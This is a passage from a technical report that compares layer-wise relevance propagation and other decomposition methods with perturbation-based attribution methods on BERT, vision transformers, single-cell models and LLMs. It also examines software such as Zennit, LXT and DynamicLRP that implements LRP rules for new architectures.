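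The position of decompositions such as LRP is less clear. They run the network only on the original input, so they cannot fail the validity requirement by creating an invalid input. But the definition also requires agreement with some family of valid interventions, and conservation does very little to ensure this. It guarantees the correct total only for removing all features at once, and only if the output is then zero. For single features, decomposing max(0, 3a − 2b) into 6 and −2 gives the same scores as gradient times input, so it misstates the effect of removing a by the same amount.

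A decomposition can pass a faithfulness test when the remaining computation is linear. For example, just before its output layer, Steerling-8B represents each hidden vector as a sum of vectors for named concepts, vectors for unnamed concepts and a remainder. The output layer is linear, so each concept contributes a separate term to the logit, and changing a concept's activation changes the logit by exactly the change in its term. This guarantee does not apply to input tokens, because many nonlinear layers separate them from the output.

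### Comparing the families fairly

A model trained with masks is the fairest setting for testing input-output behaviour. The tester could mask groups of tokens, use each explanation to predict the change in the logit, and compare the prediction with the actual change. Each group should contain several tokens, because leave-one-out already measures the effect of masking one. The groups should not be drawn according to the Shapley weights, because Shapley values are optimal for those. Masking phrases of various lengths would avoid favouring either method in this way. Every explanation should target the same logit, and random scores should serve as a control. If the fully masked input has a nonzero logit, the tester should also account for LRP dividing up the whole logit instead of the difference between the original and fully masked logits.

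If leave-one-out predicted these changes better than LRP, LRP's advocates could no longer attribute the result to unfamiliar inputs or to a test that repeats leave-one-out's own measurements. The result might not apply to models trained without masks, and it would not show whether LRP describes the model's internal steps correctly.

Researchers can test that second claim by using activation patching on single neurons and checking whether each neuron's relevance predicts the effect of patching it. This test can expose a bad decomposition, but combining activations from two inputs may again create a state the network never produces. The test also cannot rank LRP above occlusion of the input, because occlusion does not score individual neurons.

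Handwritten networks let testers apply both standards to the same model. Testers could record separately whether an explanation finds the features that affect the output and whether it finds the features that the network processes. These tests would not settle how to divide effects that several features produce together, or whether a method that works on a small handwritten network also works on a large trained one.

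## Which family does better in direct comparisons?

Surprisingly few studies compare a decomposition directly with a perturbation method. Many researchers who rank a decomposition first have tested it only against gradients and attention weights. Studies that do include a perturbation method have mixed results, and which method wins can depend on details such as how many tokens the tester removes at once.

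### LRP and leave-one-out on BERT

You et al. compared leave-one-out with AttnLRP, CP-LRP, integrated gradients and attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers. They used two versions of BERT, a 12-layer transformer, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. One version classified single sentences from SST, and the other classified full reviews from IMDB. To calculate leave-one-out scores, they masked one token at a time and recorded the change in the logit of the predicted class. They then measured how closely the other methods' scores correlated with these, and ran deletion tests on every method, including leave-one-out.

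| Dataset | Method | Correlation with leave-one-out | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.11 | 0.78 |
| | AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| | CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| | Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| | Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
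| IMDB | Leave-one-out | 1.00 | −0.94 | 2.20 | 3.14 |
| | AttnLRP | 0.25 | −2.64 | 3.72 | 6.36 |
| | CP-LRP | 0.26 | −3.02 | 3.73 | 6.75 |
| | Attention rollout | 0.04 | 1.38 | 2.85 | 1.47 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 2.70 | 1.98 | −0.72 |

On SST, leave-one-out and the two LRP methods have almost the same gap. AttnLRP is much better at finding the tokens whose removal lowers the logit, while leave-one-out is better at finding the tokens whose removal has little effect, so using only one of the two deletion orders would have shown a clear winner. On IMDB, both LRP methods beat leave-one-out in both orders, and their gaps are about twice as large.

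According to You and colleagues, Achtibat and colleagues found in their original evaluation that AttnLRP improved on CP-LRP in deletion and insertion tests. On BERT, AttnLRP leads CP-LRP by only 0.04 on SST and trails it by 0.39 on IMDB.

### Why LRP can win while disagreeing with leave-one-out

The correlations seem hard to reconcile with the deletion results. Leave-one-out measures each token's effect directly, and AttnLRP's scores correlate with it at only 0.22 or 0.25, yet AttnLRP does as well or better in a deletion test.

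One possible reason is redundancy. Suppose a review contains the words "superb", "delightful" and "nice". The first two add 6 to the logit whether one or both appear, and "nice" adds 1, so the logit is 7. As with the maximum of two equal inputs, leave-one-out gives "superb" and "delightful" a score of zero each, while a decomposition that splits the 6 equally gives them 3 each.

| Method | "superb" | "delightful" | "nice" | Most relevant first | Least relevant first |
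|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7, 6, 6, 0 | 7, 7, 1, 0 |
| Decomposition, equal split | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7, 7, 1, 0 | 7, 6, 6, 0 |

The two sets of scores have a correlation of −1, yet the decomposition does better in both deletion orders. Leave-one-out correctly predicts only the first removal, so a low correlation with it is not by itself evidence that an explanation is unfaithful, although You and colleagues treat leave-one-out as the ground truth.

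The example does not show that decomposition beats perturbation in general, because the Shapley values are also 3, 3 and 1. Not every decomposition does well here either. A winner-take-all rule might give "superb" 6 and "delightful" 0, which would make the two deletion curves identical.

You and colleagues did not test whether redundancy explains their results, and the IMDB results have another likely cause. To save computation, they removed IMDB tokens in blocks of 16 during the deletion tests, but they calculated leave-one-out scores for single tokens. Removing one word from a long review may barely change the logit, so these scores are a poor guide to the effect of removing a whole block. You and colleagues could have calculated leave-one-out scores for whole blocks instead. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so this would take no more than 32 extra runs per review, and it would by definition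 identify the most damaging block to remove first.

The IMDB result is good evidence that LRP ranks blocks of text better than single-token leave-one-out, but it does not show whether LRP would beat a perturbation method applied to the blocks. On SST, where both the scores and the test used single tokens, the methods are nearly tied.

### The effect of a single layer's rule

The tie on SST also depends on the propagation rules. You et al. started from AttnLRP and switched individual layers to CP-LRP's fixed attention weights. Switching only layer 7 lowered the gap from 0.83 to 0.74, below that of leave-one-out, while switching only layer 10 raised it to 0.93. The best combination kept AttnLRP's rules in the first layer and used CP-LRP's in the other 11, for a gap of 0.98. So on SST, the rule in one layer can matter more than the choice between LRP and leave-one-out. On IMDB, the gap stayed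 between 6.33 and 6.76 whichever layers they switched.

Changing a rule can also improve one measure and worsen the other. The rule change in layer 7 reduced the SST gap but increased the correlation with leave-one-out from 0.22 to 0.27.

You et al. conclude that passing relevance through the softmax does the most damage in the middle and later layers. The SST correlations fit this, since they peak at 0.55 when layers 7 to 12 hold the attention weights fixed. The IMDB correlations fit less well. They rise from 0.25 to 0.30 when the first seven layers hold these weights fixed, but fall to 0.20 when only the last two do.

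### Occlusion, RISE and LIME on a vision transformer

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 attribution methods on eight image classifiers, using 1,000 images that come with outlines of the objects. Three of the methods, occlusion, LIME and RISE, are perturbation methods. RISE runs the model on many randomly masked copies of an image and averages the masks, weighting each by the model's output for the class. A pixel therefore scores highly if the output tends to be high when that pixel is visible.

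AttnLRP appears on only one network, the standard vision transformer ViT-B/16. Its published rules do not cover the attention variants in the other six transformers, and the eighth network is convolutional. The perturbation methods ran on all eight. These are the results for ViT-B/16:

| Method | Pointing game | Faithfulness estimate | Faithfulness correlation | Maximum sensitivity (lower is better) |
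|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | −0.025 | −0.009 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 0.76 | 0.079 | 0.001 | 1.00 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.089 | −0.006 | 0.19 |
| LIME | 0.87 | −0.051 | −0.014 | 1.68 |

The pointing game measures how often the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box around the object. A random pixel falls inside the box about 61% of the time. The two faithfulness measures compare the attributions with how the output changes when the tester alters parts of the image. Maximum sensitivity measures how much the heatmap changes when the image changes slightly.

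On the faithfulness estimate, RISE and occlusion score highest of the 13 methods, and AttnLRP scores below zero. This is the clearest result in favour of perturbation, but it is weak because the differences between methods across the eight networks narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055 after correction for multiple tests). AttnLRP was not part of that test because it ran on a single network.

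Another problem is that Nishankar and colleagues replaced every heatmap score with its absolute value before calculating any of the measures. For the neuron 3a − 2b at a = 2 and b = 1, this turns the scores 6 and −2 into 6 and 2, so the explanation wrongly implies that removing b lowers the output. A signed method such as AttnLRP then does poorly because the benchmark discarded its signs. RISE is unaffected because its scores are averages of non-negative numbers. Occlusion also loses its signs, but it still did well.

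The faithfulness correlation did not distinguish between the methods (p = 0.57). Each of its 20 runs per image altered only 224 features of an image with 50,176 pixels, which may be too few to change the output much.

In the pointing game, which measures localization rather than faithfulness, AttnLRP ranked between LIME and the other two perturbation methods. Grad-CAM, a gradient method, had the best score on ViT-B/16, 0.93. It explains the output in terms of a late layer and then enlarges the coarse map to the size of the image, whereas AttnLRP goes all the way back to the input. Rao and colleagues had earlier found that some differences between attribution methods vanish when all of them explain the output at the same depth in the network, so part of Grad-CAM's lead may come from stopping at a late layer.

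The ranking on ViT-B/16 may not hold for other networks either. Nishankar and colleagues compared the methods' pointing-game rankings across pairs of networks and found an average correlation of only 0.35.

AttnLRP is clearly faster. It took 57 milliseconds per image, whereas RISE averaged 0.67 seconds, LIME 1.5 seconds and occlusion 11 seconds, although these averages cover all eight networks.

### Models of single cells

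LRP wins most consistently in biology. Single-cell foundation models are transformers trained on measurements of each gene's activity in individual cells. In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on top of three such models to predict a cell's type. They altered genes in order of attribution and measured the gap between the two deletion curves for the predicted type's logit. Two of the models, built on the language models Pythia-410M and Gemma2-2B, take a cell as input in the form of a list of gene names sorted by activity. The third, scGPT, takes each gene's name together with its activity.

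| Method | Pythia-410M | Gemma2-2B | scGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, fixed attention weights | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| LRP, AttnLRP rules for attention | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Gradient times input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |
| Attention rollout | 0.017 | −0.002 | 0.885 |
| Random | 0.013 | 0.005 | −0.008 |

LRP scores highest on every model, but the comparison includes no perturbation methods. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used the same test to select the combination of LRP rules for each model, which gives LRP an advantage because they kept whichever combination scored best.

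The two versions of LRP differ by 0.085 on Pythia, where the weaker one leads integrated gradients by only 0.038, so the choice of rules affects how convincing that win is. On Gemma and scGPT, even the weaker version is far ahead of all the other methods, so selection between the two versions cannot explain those results. However, the table does not show how much the other rules, such as those for activation functions, contributed.

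The same study contains a small comparison with perturbation. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues simulated cells with 128 genes, each responding to ten others through known connections. They trained a model to predict how a cell's gene activity changes when an experimenter alters one gene. The model receives unaltered cells and a label identifying the altered gene.

LRP estimated how much this label contributed to the predicted activity of each gene. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also removed the label and recorded the change in the prediction. The choice of family made little difference in this case. With signs ignored, the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.81, and they matched the simulated connections about equally well.

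They also examined a separate input, the altered gene's activity in the unaltered cells. LRP's scores for this input identified the genes that the altered gene directly controls somewhat better than chance (p = 0.001), while masking scores stayed close to chance. This slightly favours LRP, but the scores were compared with the simulation's connections rather than the model's own computation. The model may have failed to learn many of those connections, because it predicted overall gene activity less accurately than a baseline that makes the same prediction for every altered gene (an error of 0.855 compared with 0.606).

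### Rankings without a perturbation rival

Two other recent papers show that decompositions can lose to simpler methods, and that they differ greatly from one another.

*What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026) proposes BiCAM for vision transformers. BiCAM combines attention weights, value vectors and gradients from the last two thirds of the layers. To test faithfulness, Su and Luo set the 196 patches of an image to zero one at a time and measured the gap between the deletion curves. They compared BiCAM with methods including AG-CAM, which also weights attention by gradients, and an early adaptation of LRP to vision transformers that does not keep the signs of contributions.

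| Method | ImageNet | VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiCAM | 0.382 | 0.463 | 0.441 |
| AG-CAM | 0.369 | 0.427 | 0.414 |
| Early LRP adaptation | 0.340 | 0.403 | 0.398 |
| Attention rollout | 0.269 | 0.148 | 0.181 |

The LRP variant came third on all three datasets. This counts against that variant, but not necessarily against AttnLRP or CP-LRP, which Su and Luo did not test. The result doesn't favor perturbation methods either, because BiCAM never alters the input. Within one attention layer, BiCAM multiplies each patch's attention weight by its value and by the gradient, which is close to what CP-LRP does with fixed weights.

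One difference is that BiCAM softens the attention weights by dividing the scores by 2 before the softmax. In the earlier attention layer, with scores of 1.1 and 0 and values of 4 and 8, the actual weights give the tokens contributions of 3 and 2. The softened weights are about 0.63 and 0.37, so the contributions become 2.5 and 2.9, and the second token now ranks first. Yet softening improved the test results on VOC, where the gap rose from 0.447 with the actual weights to 0.463 after dividing the scores by 2 and 0.490 after dividing them by 3. A deletion score can therefore rise as an explanation moves away from the numbers the network computed. If faithfulness is defined by the network's internal steps, a small lead in such a test is not decisive.

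Su and Luo left out ViT-Shapley, which trains a second network to estimate Shapley values, partly because it could not handle 1,000 classes. They mention its score of 0.294 on a ten-class dataset, which can't be compared with scores on other datasets.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) compares two decompositions for language models. Its own method, LTP, starts from the vector that the output layer uses to compute the target token's logit and carries it backward through the network with the activations fixed. An input token's score is the product of its own vector and the vector that arrives at its position. LTP uses weights set by the user where the half-rule would split the score equally between two branches. It uses AttnLRP's rule for the softmax, so its scores need not sum to the logit.

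Jantsch and colleagues compared LTP with the forward method DePass on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They replaced either the highest-ranked tokens or all the other tokens with zero vectors, and measured the probability of the correct next token each time. The total score is the probability that remains when only the highest-ranked tokens are kept minus the probability that remains when they are removed, combined over several choices of how many tokens to keep or remove. The tasks were completing factual statements (Known 1000), answering questions about a passage (SQuAD) and classifying film reviews (IMDB).

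| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |
| Attention, last layer | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Attention, average of layers | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| DePass | 16.28 | 59.16 | −15.84 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |

LTP performs best on all three tasks, although averaged attention weights come close on SQuAD. DePass does worse than raw attention on all three and worse than random scores on IMDB, where keeping its highest-ranked tokens preserved less probability than keeping random ones. DePass reconstructs the hidden states exactly and LTP does not conserve the score, so exact reconstruction did not predict how well the methods performed.

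DePass's softmax rule may explain the IMDB result by spreading relevance over irrelevant tokens in long reviews. But DePass did much better on SQuAD, which also involves passages of text, so this cannot be the whole explanation. The comparison includes no perturbation method. It also omits AttnLRP, even though LTP uses AttnLRP's softmax rule.

### Internal components

Comparisons inside the network instead measure how well LRP coefficients predict the results of activation patching. This method swaps in activations from a second prompt and serves as the standard here.

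In their paper on RelP, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared it with attribution patching, the approximation that uses ordinary gradients. They used 100 pairs of prompts such as "After Tom and Anna went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", where the next word should be "Anna". The second prompt of each pair swaps the roles of the two names. The output is the difference between the two names' logits.

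A comparison of RelP and attribution patching covered eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. It tested how closely each method matched activation patching on the attention outputs, the feed-forward outputs and the residual stream, which is the running vector to which each layer adds its result. RelP was the closer match across the models. The gap was largest for the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 Large, where the correlation with activation patching was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching. The improvement was also large for the residual stream but smaller for attention outputs, possibly because RelP holds attention weights fixed.

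Normalization helps explain why gradients fail. In the earlier RMSNorm example, the vector (3, 4) gives a first output of 0.85. If patching changes the 3 to −3, the vector's length stays the same and the output falls by 1.70. The gradient predicts a fall of only 1.09 because it accounts for how a small change to the 3 would alter the denominator. RelP holds the denominator fixed and predicts exactly 1.70.

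The result reverses if the patch instead doubles the vector to (6, 8). The output does not change, as the gradient correctly predicts, while RelP predicts a rise of 0.85. RelP's treatment of normalization therefore works best when a patch changes a vector's direction more than its length. That condition is plausible when two prompts differ only in the order of the names, but less so when they have little in common.

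Correlation also ignores scale, so estimates that are all ten times too large can still correlate perfectly with activation patching. Patching one component at a time misses redundancy, just as leave-one-out does, so a method that closely matches activation patching will miss it too.

A second experiment avoids that problem by testing whole groups of components. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues looked for the parts of Pythia-70M that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "the athlete that the managers like does". The components were features from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few more interpretable features. They kept the components that a method ranked highest, replaced all others with their average activations and calculated

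(score with the group − score with everything averaged) / (full score − score with everything averaged)

If the full model scores 4, the averaged model 1 and the group 3.4, the group reproduces (3.4 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 80% of the behaviour. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance. RelP chose groups about as well as integrated gradients with ten steps, and somewhat better when the components were single neurons. It needed only two forward passes and one backward pass.

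These results are strong evidence that LRP rules predict the effects of interventions inside a model better than plain gradients do. They cannot show that LRP is more faithful than activation patching, because the first experiment uses activation patching as the ground truth and the second uses a similar intervention.

### What the comparisons have in common

The table also includes the experiment in which Du and colleagues tested REAT on recurrent networks.

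| Study | Model | Rivals | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues (REAT) | GRU, LSTM, bidirectional GRU | LIME, gradient methods | Delete half of a review | REAT first on all three |
| You and colleagues, SST | BERT | Leave-one-out, integrated gradients, rollout | Delete single tokens | LRP and leave-one-out nearly tied |
| You and colleagues, IMDB | BERT | Same | Delete blocks of 16 tokens | LRP well ahead of single-token leave-one-out |
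| Nishankar and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | Occlusion, RISE, LIME, others | Faithfulness estimate, without signs | RISE and occlusion ahead of AttnLRP |
| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, cell types | Three single-cell models | Gradient methods, rollout | Alter genes in order | LRP first on all three |
| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, altered genes | scGPT with a prediction module | Removing or masking an input | Match with simulated connections | Tied on the label; LRP slightly ahead on the gene |
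| Su and Luo | ViT-B/16 | BiCAM, AG-CAM, rollout | Delete patches | Early LRP adaptation third of four |
| Jantsch and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DePass, attention, gradient methods | Remove or keep top tokens | LTP first; DePass below random on IMDB |
| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues (RelP) | Eight language models | Attribution patching | Match with activation patching | RelP closer, least so for attention |

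The most consistent finding is that well-chosen LRP rules beat plain gradients and attention rollout on transformers. Not every decomposition beats these baselines, as DePass and the early LRP adaptation show. Integrated gradients sometimes performs nearly as well as well-chosen LRP rules.

The evidence that decomposition methods beat perturbation methods is weaker. REAT beat LIME, and LRP beat leave-one-out when the test removed blocks of text, but perturbation methods did better on the vision benchmark, though by a doubtful measure. Neither family has a clear lead when the scores and the test use the same units, as on SST. No experiment in the table compares LRP on a language model with Shapley values or with leave-one-out applied to whole phrases, the perturbation methods best suited to handling redundancy.

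Researchers have also tuned the two families unequally. They chose LRP's rules for the single-cell models by the rules' scores in the deletion test itself, but ran leave-one-out on IMDB with blocks of the wrong size. A fairer study would choose the rules and the block size on one set of texts and compare the methods on another.

The results support using LRP to rank features or components when perturbing each one would take too long. They do not establish that LRP's explanations are more faithful than those of a perturbation method with enough runs and suitable groups of features.

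## Can rules be produced for any architecture?

LRP explains an output in one backward pass, but someone must first supply a rule for every operation in the network. Developers have to repeat this work when a new architecture appears. Recent software automates much of the programming, but people still choose the rules.

### Supporting a new layer

Suppose a new network contains a gated skip connection, which mixes a layer's input x with a transformed version u:

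y = g·u + (1 − g)·x

The network computes the gate g, a number between 0 and 1, from x. At x = 5, u = 10 and g = 0.2, the output is 2 + 4 = 6.

The developer first lists the layer's operations. Here they are two multiplications, an addition and a subtraction, plus whatever computes u and g. The 0-rule can handle the addition and subtraction. For the multiplications, the developer can either hold the gate g constant, so that it receives no relevance, or use the half-rule, which gives each factor half of the product's relevance. The developer then writes the chosen rule as code for the backward pass and attaches it to the layer. If the network also contains batch normalization, the developer may need to merge it into the neighbouring layer.

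Then the developer can test the rules. One test is to add up the relevance. Another is to rewrite the layer without changing its function, for example as x + g(u − x), and compare the results:

| Rule | Version | u | x | g | Constant 1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant gate | g·u + (1 − g)·x | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Constant gate | x + g(u − x) | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Half-rule | g·u + (1 − g)·x | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 6 |
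| Half-rule | x + g(u − x) | 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 6 |

In the third row, the number 1 in (1 − g) absorbs 2.5 of the relevance, so only 3.5 can reach the input. The half-rule also gives x more than twice as much relevance in one version as in the other. Treating the gate as constant passes both tests but omits the gate's influence. If g rose from 0.2 to 0.8, y would rise from 6 to 9. A deletion test on the whole network can show whether this omission matters. If the tokens that control the gate received little relevance but removing them changes the output greatly, the developer needs a different rule.

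### Attaching rules with Zennit and LXT

Zennit is a library for running LRP in PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning framework. PyTorch networks consist of modules, such as linear or attention layers. Zennit attaches a piece of code, called a hook, to each module. The hook replaces the usual gradient with relevance during the backward pass.

Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers* describes three components. Rules specify how to overwrite a module's gradient, composites assign rules to modules, and canonizers convert some modules to a standard form. A composite can select modules by name or type. For example, the composite EpsilonGammaBox uses the zB-rule for the input layer, the gamma rule for convolutions and the epsilon rule for fully connected layers.

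A composite can apply the same rule set to any network built from known modules. But if a new module contains several operations, the developer must split it into known modules or write a rule for the whole module.

LXT (LRP eXplains Transformers), the software for AttnLRP, provides operations that compute the usual outputs in the forward pass but return relevance in the backward pass. Users must replace the original operations in a model's source code with these. LXT's *Quickstart for the Mathematical Explicit Version* offers code modified this way for Llama 2, T5 and Mixtral 8x7B.

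Lee, Smith-Halverson and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, object that every model needs its own modified copy. They list the model families that LXT supported at the time: Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2 and 3, BERT, GPT-2 and vision transformers. They say that even moving from Llama 2 to Llama 3 required manual changes.

### Changing the gradient

Developers can avoid most of the special code for the backward pass by holding chosen terms constant and then computing ordinary gradient times input, as Ali and colleagues did for CP-LRP. LXT's *How does the Input*Gradient Framework work?* credits this way of implementing AttnLRP to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. This approach needs fewer operations than the original rules, which add steps to PyTorch's normal backward pass.

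With square brackets around each constant, the main rewritings are:

| Rule | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Constant denominator | x / s | x / [s] |
| Identity rule | f(z) | z · [f(z) / z] |
| Half-rule | ab | 0.5ab + 0.5[ab] |
| Gamma rule | z | z′ · [z / z′] |

In the last row, z is a neuron's weighted sum and z′ is the same sum with its positive weights multiplied by 1 + γ. For neuron h₁ in the earlier example, z is 1. With γ = 1, z′ is 4 − 1 = 3, so the bracket is 1/3. Gradient times input then gives x₁ a share of 4/3 and x₂ a share of −1/3, as the gamma rule does.

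The earlier gated unit, with z = 2 in the gate and 1 in the other branch, shows how the identity rule and half-rule combine. The identity rule replaces SiLU(z) with 0.88z, treating 0.88 as a constant, and the half-rule halves the gradient of each factor. The gate's score is 2 × 0.88 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.88, and the other branch's is 1 × 1.76 × 0.5 = 0.88.

AttnLRP's softmax rule needs no rewriting at all. If g_i is the gradient with respect to attention weight s_i, the gradient with respect to its score z_i is s_i(g_i − Σ s_j g_j). Multiplying this by z_i gives

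z_i (s_i g_i − s_i Σ s_j g_j)

The relevance of each weight is R′_i = s_i g_i, so the expression equals z_i(R′_i − s_i ΣR′), which is AttnLRP's rule. Putting the weights in brackets gives CP-LRP instead.

The shortcut needs a small stabilizer wherever a bracket contains a ratio, because the program would otherwise divide by zero when z or z′ is zero. More importantly, someone still has to find the right terms in each model's code and decide which to hold constant.

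### DynamicLRP: rules for single operations

Lee and colleagues' method, DynamicLRP, attaches rules to tensor operations instead of modules. Tensors are arrays of numbers, and operations on them include addition, matrix multiplication, reshaping and softmax. Researchers can invent any number of modules, but most combine the same operations. DynamicLRP has rules for 47 operations, and each rule can pass relevance through its operation in any module that uses it.

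PyTorch records the operations of a forward pass in a computation graph, which it follows backward to compute gradients. DynamicLRP propagates relevance backward through the same graph, starting at the output. It normally processes an operation only after relevance has arrived from every later operation that used its result. At a skip connection, for example, it waits for the relevance from both paths.

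The difficulty is that PyTorch stores only the numbers it needs for gradients. For a product ab, the gradient with respect to a is b, so PyTorch keeps both factors. For a sum a + b, both gradients are 1 whatever the values, so it discards a and b. But DynamicLRP's rule for addition needs them, because it divides relevance according to their absolute sizes:

R_a = R |a| / (|a| + |b|) and R_b = R |b| / (|a| + |b|)

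Lee and colleagues solve this with a placeholder that they call a promise. Suppose relevance of 1 arrives at a sum a + b. The first term is the output of a ReLU, 3, which PyTorch has stored. The second is the output of another ReLU, 2, after a separate operation has changed its sign. PyTorch has stored the 2 but not the −2. DynamicLRP then proceeds as follows:

1. It creates a promise with one branch for each missing term and puts the division of relevance on hold.
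2. The first branch moves back through the graph, reaches the first ReLU and retrieves the 3.
3. The second branch reaches the sign change, records both its forward operation and its relevance rule, and continues to the second ReLU, where it finds the 2.
4. The algorithm repeats the recorded forward operation on the 2 and recovers the −2.
5. It gives the two terms 0.6 and 0.4, then uses the recorded relevance rule to carry the 0.4 past the sign change to the second ReLU.

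Lee and colleagues argue that a search like this can always end because every path backward eventually reaches an input or a parameter, whose value is available. Six types of operation always or sometimes need promises: addition, sums over a tensor, means, concatenation, stacking and unbinding, which splits a tensor into slices. If a branch meets another such operation before it finds a stored value, DynamicLRP nests a second promise inside the first and resolves the inner one first.

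Skip connections can deadlock the search. For example, one branch may have found its value and be waiting for the promise to finish, while the other has reached an operation that is waiting for relevance from the first branch. DynamicLRP breaks the deadlock by letting the second branch retrieve the activation early, while holding back relevance until the normal order allows it.

Lee and colleagues prove that this adds only a limited amount of recomputation, because different promises never repeat the same internal operations. The running time therefore grows with the size of the graph at the same rate as a normal backward pass. Memory use grows with the number of promises. The tested vision transformer needs 224 promises in a graph of 779 nodes. The algorithm can also save the search paths for later runs.

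### Coverage and test results

*Always Keep Your Promises* describes DynamicLRP in its abstract as "the first truly model-agnostic LRP solution". The evidence is that DynamicLRP covers 31,464 of 31,465 nodes in 15 models for images, audio and language, including the state-space model Mamba. (The node counts for the individual models add up to only 30,865.) The one uncovered node, in an audio model, is a weight normalization, which computes a layer's weights instead of processing its activations.

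A node counts as covered if the software has a rule for it, regardless of the rule's quality. Lee and colleagues tested attributions on only five of the 15 models. They report full coverage for Mamba but no deletion test, so it is unclear how general rules compare with MambaLRP, which holds the state coefficients constant.

The test on VGG16 used 3,800 photographs, with 1,024 pixels blurred at a time. The test on ViT-B/16 used 1,000 small images, with four patches blurred at a time. The gap is again the area between the two deletion curves. SmoothGrad, one of the baselines, averages gradients over noisy copies of an image.

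| Model | Method | Gap | Iterations per second | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | DynamicLRP | 1.77 | 21.8 | 2.3 GB |
| | LRP in Zennit | 1.69 | 29.4 | 1.4 GB |
| | SmoothGrad | 1.50 | 8.9 | 0.9 GB |
| ViT-B/16 | DynamicLRP | 1.46 | 9.7 | 1.6 GB |
| | AttnLRP | 1.46 | 6.0 | 0.96 GB |
| | Gradient times input | −0.003 | 59.9 | 2.1 GB |

DynamicLRP matches the specialised software on the transformer and runs about 60% faster, but uses about 70% more memory. On VGG16, it is slower than Zennit but has a slightly larger gap. The larger gap comes entirely from finding unimportant pixels, since blurring Zennit's most relevant pixels lowered the score more than blurring DynamicLRP's.

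These scores test the rules more than the promises. A promise retrieves numbers that PyTorch discarded, and two programs that apply the same rules to the same numbers produce the same attributions. DynamicLRP's lead on VGG16 must therefore come from differences in the rules or their settings.

The same is true of the tests where DynamicLRP did worse. On Llama-3.2-1B, AttnLRP had a larger gap for film reviews (3.73 against 3.18) and for predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles (3.16 against 2.59). AttnLRP must have ranked some tokens better by this measure, because the result of a ranking test depends only on the order of the tokens. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to DynamicLRP spreading relevance more widely, whereas AttnLRP produces sharper peaks that they say score better on ranking tests, but spreading relevance more evenly would affect the result only if it changed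 that order.

For question answering, Lee and colleagues checked whether the highest-scoring token in the passage fell within the answer the model had chosen. On BERT, it did 98.6% of the time with DynamicLRP and 80.5% with AttnLRP. The AttnLRP software did not support the other two models tested, RoBERTa and Flan-T5, so the comparison shows a benefit of DynamicLRP's wider coverage. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, since a model may choose a name because of the words "written by" in front of it, and a faithful explanation could then give those words more relevance than the name.

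These comparisons show that automated LRP can compete with handmade LRP on several models. None of them includes leave-one-out, occlusion or LIME, so they do not show how LRP compares with perturbation methods.

### The choices inside an automated rule

Even addition requires a convention for dividing relevance between its terms. For 3 + (−2) = 1 with a relevance of 1, the 0-rule gives the terms 3 and −2, which are also their leave-one-out effects. DynamicLRP divides the relevance in proportion to the terms' absolute size, giving them 0.6 and 0.4, which makes −2 appear to have supported the output. The same division served earlier in this report as a counterexample to the idea that conservation makes shares sensible.

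One reason to use the rule anyway is that it is more stable than the 0-rule. No share can be larger than the relevance being divided, so terms that nearly cancel never get large opposing shares. This stability may be useful in a transformer, which adds a result to its running vector twice in every block, but the rule ignores the signs of the terms.

The convention also depends on how a programmer groups a longer sum. For 3 + (−2) + 1 = 2, with a relevance of 2, the shares are:

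| Rule and grouping | 3 | −2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute size, (3 + (−2)) + 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Absolute size, 3 + ((−2) + 1) | 1.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0-rule, either grouping | 3.00 | −2.00 | 1.00 |

The last term receives half the relevance in one version and about a twelfth in the other. Anyone who uses the rule for additions should therefore include regrouped sums in the test for equivalent implementations.

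An operation's type also does not determine its purpose. A multiplication may apply a gate, an attention weight or a normalization factor, and the rules for transformers treat these differently. Suppose an algorithm used the half-rule for every multiplication, and a programmer wrote RMSNorm as squaring, averaging, taking a reciprocal square root and multiplying. For the vector (3, 4), the first output is 0.849. The entry 3 would receive half of this directly. The other half would go to the normalization factor and then back to both entries in proportion to their squares, 9 and 16. In total, the entry 3 would receive 0.58 and the entry 4 would receive 0.27.

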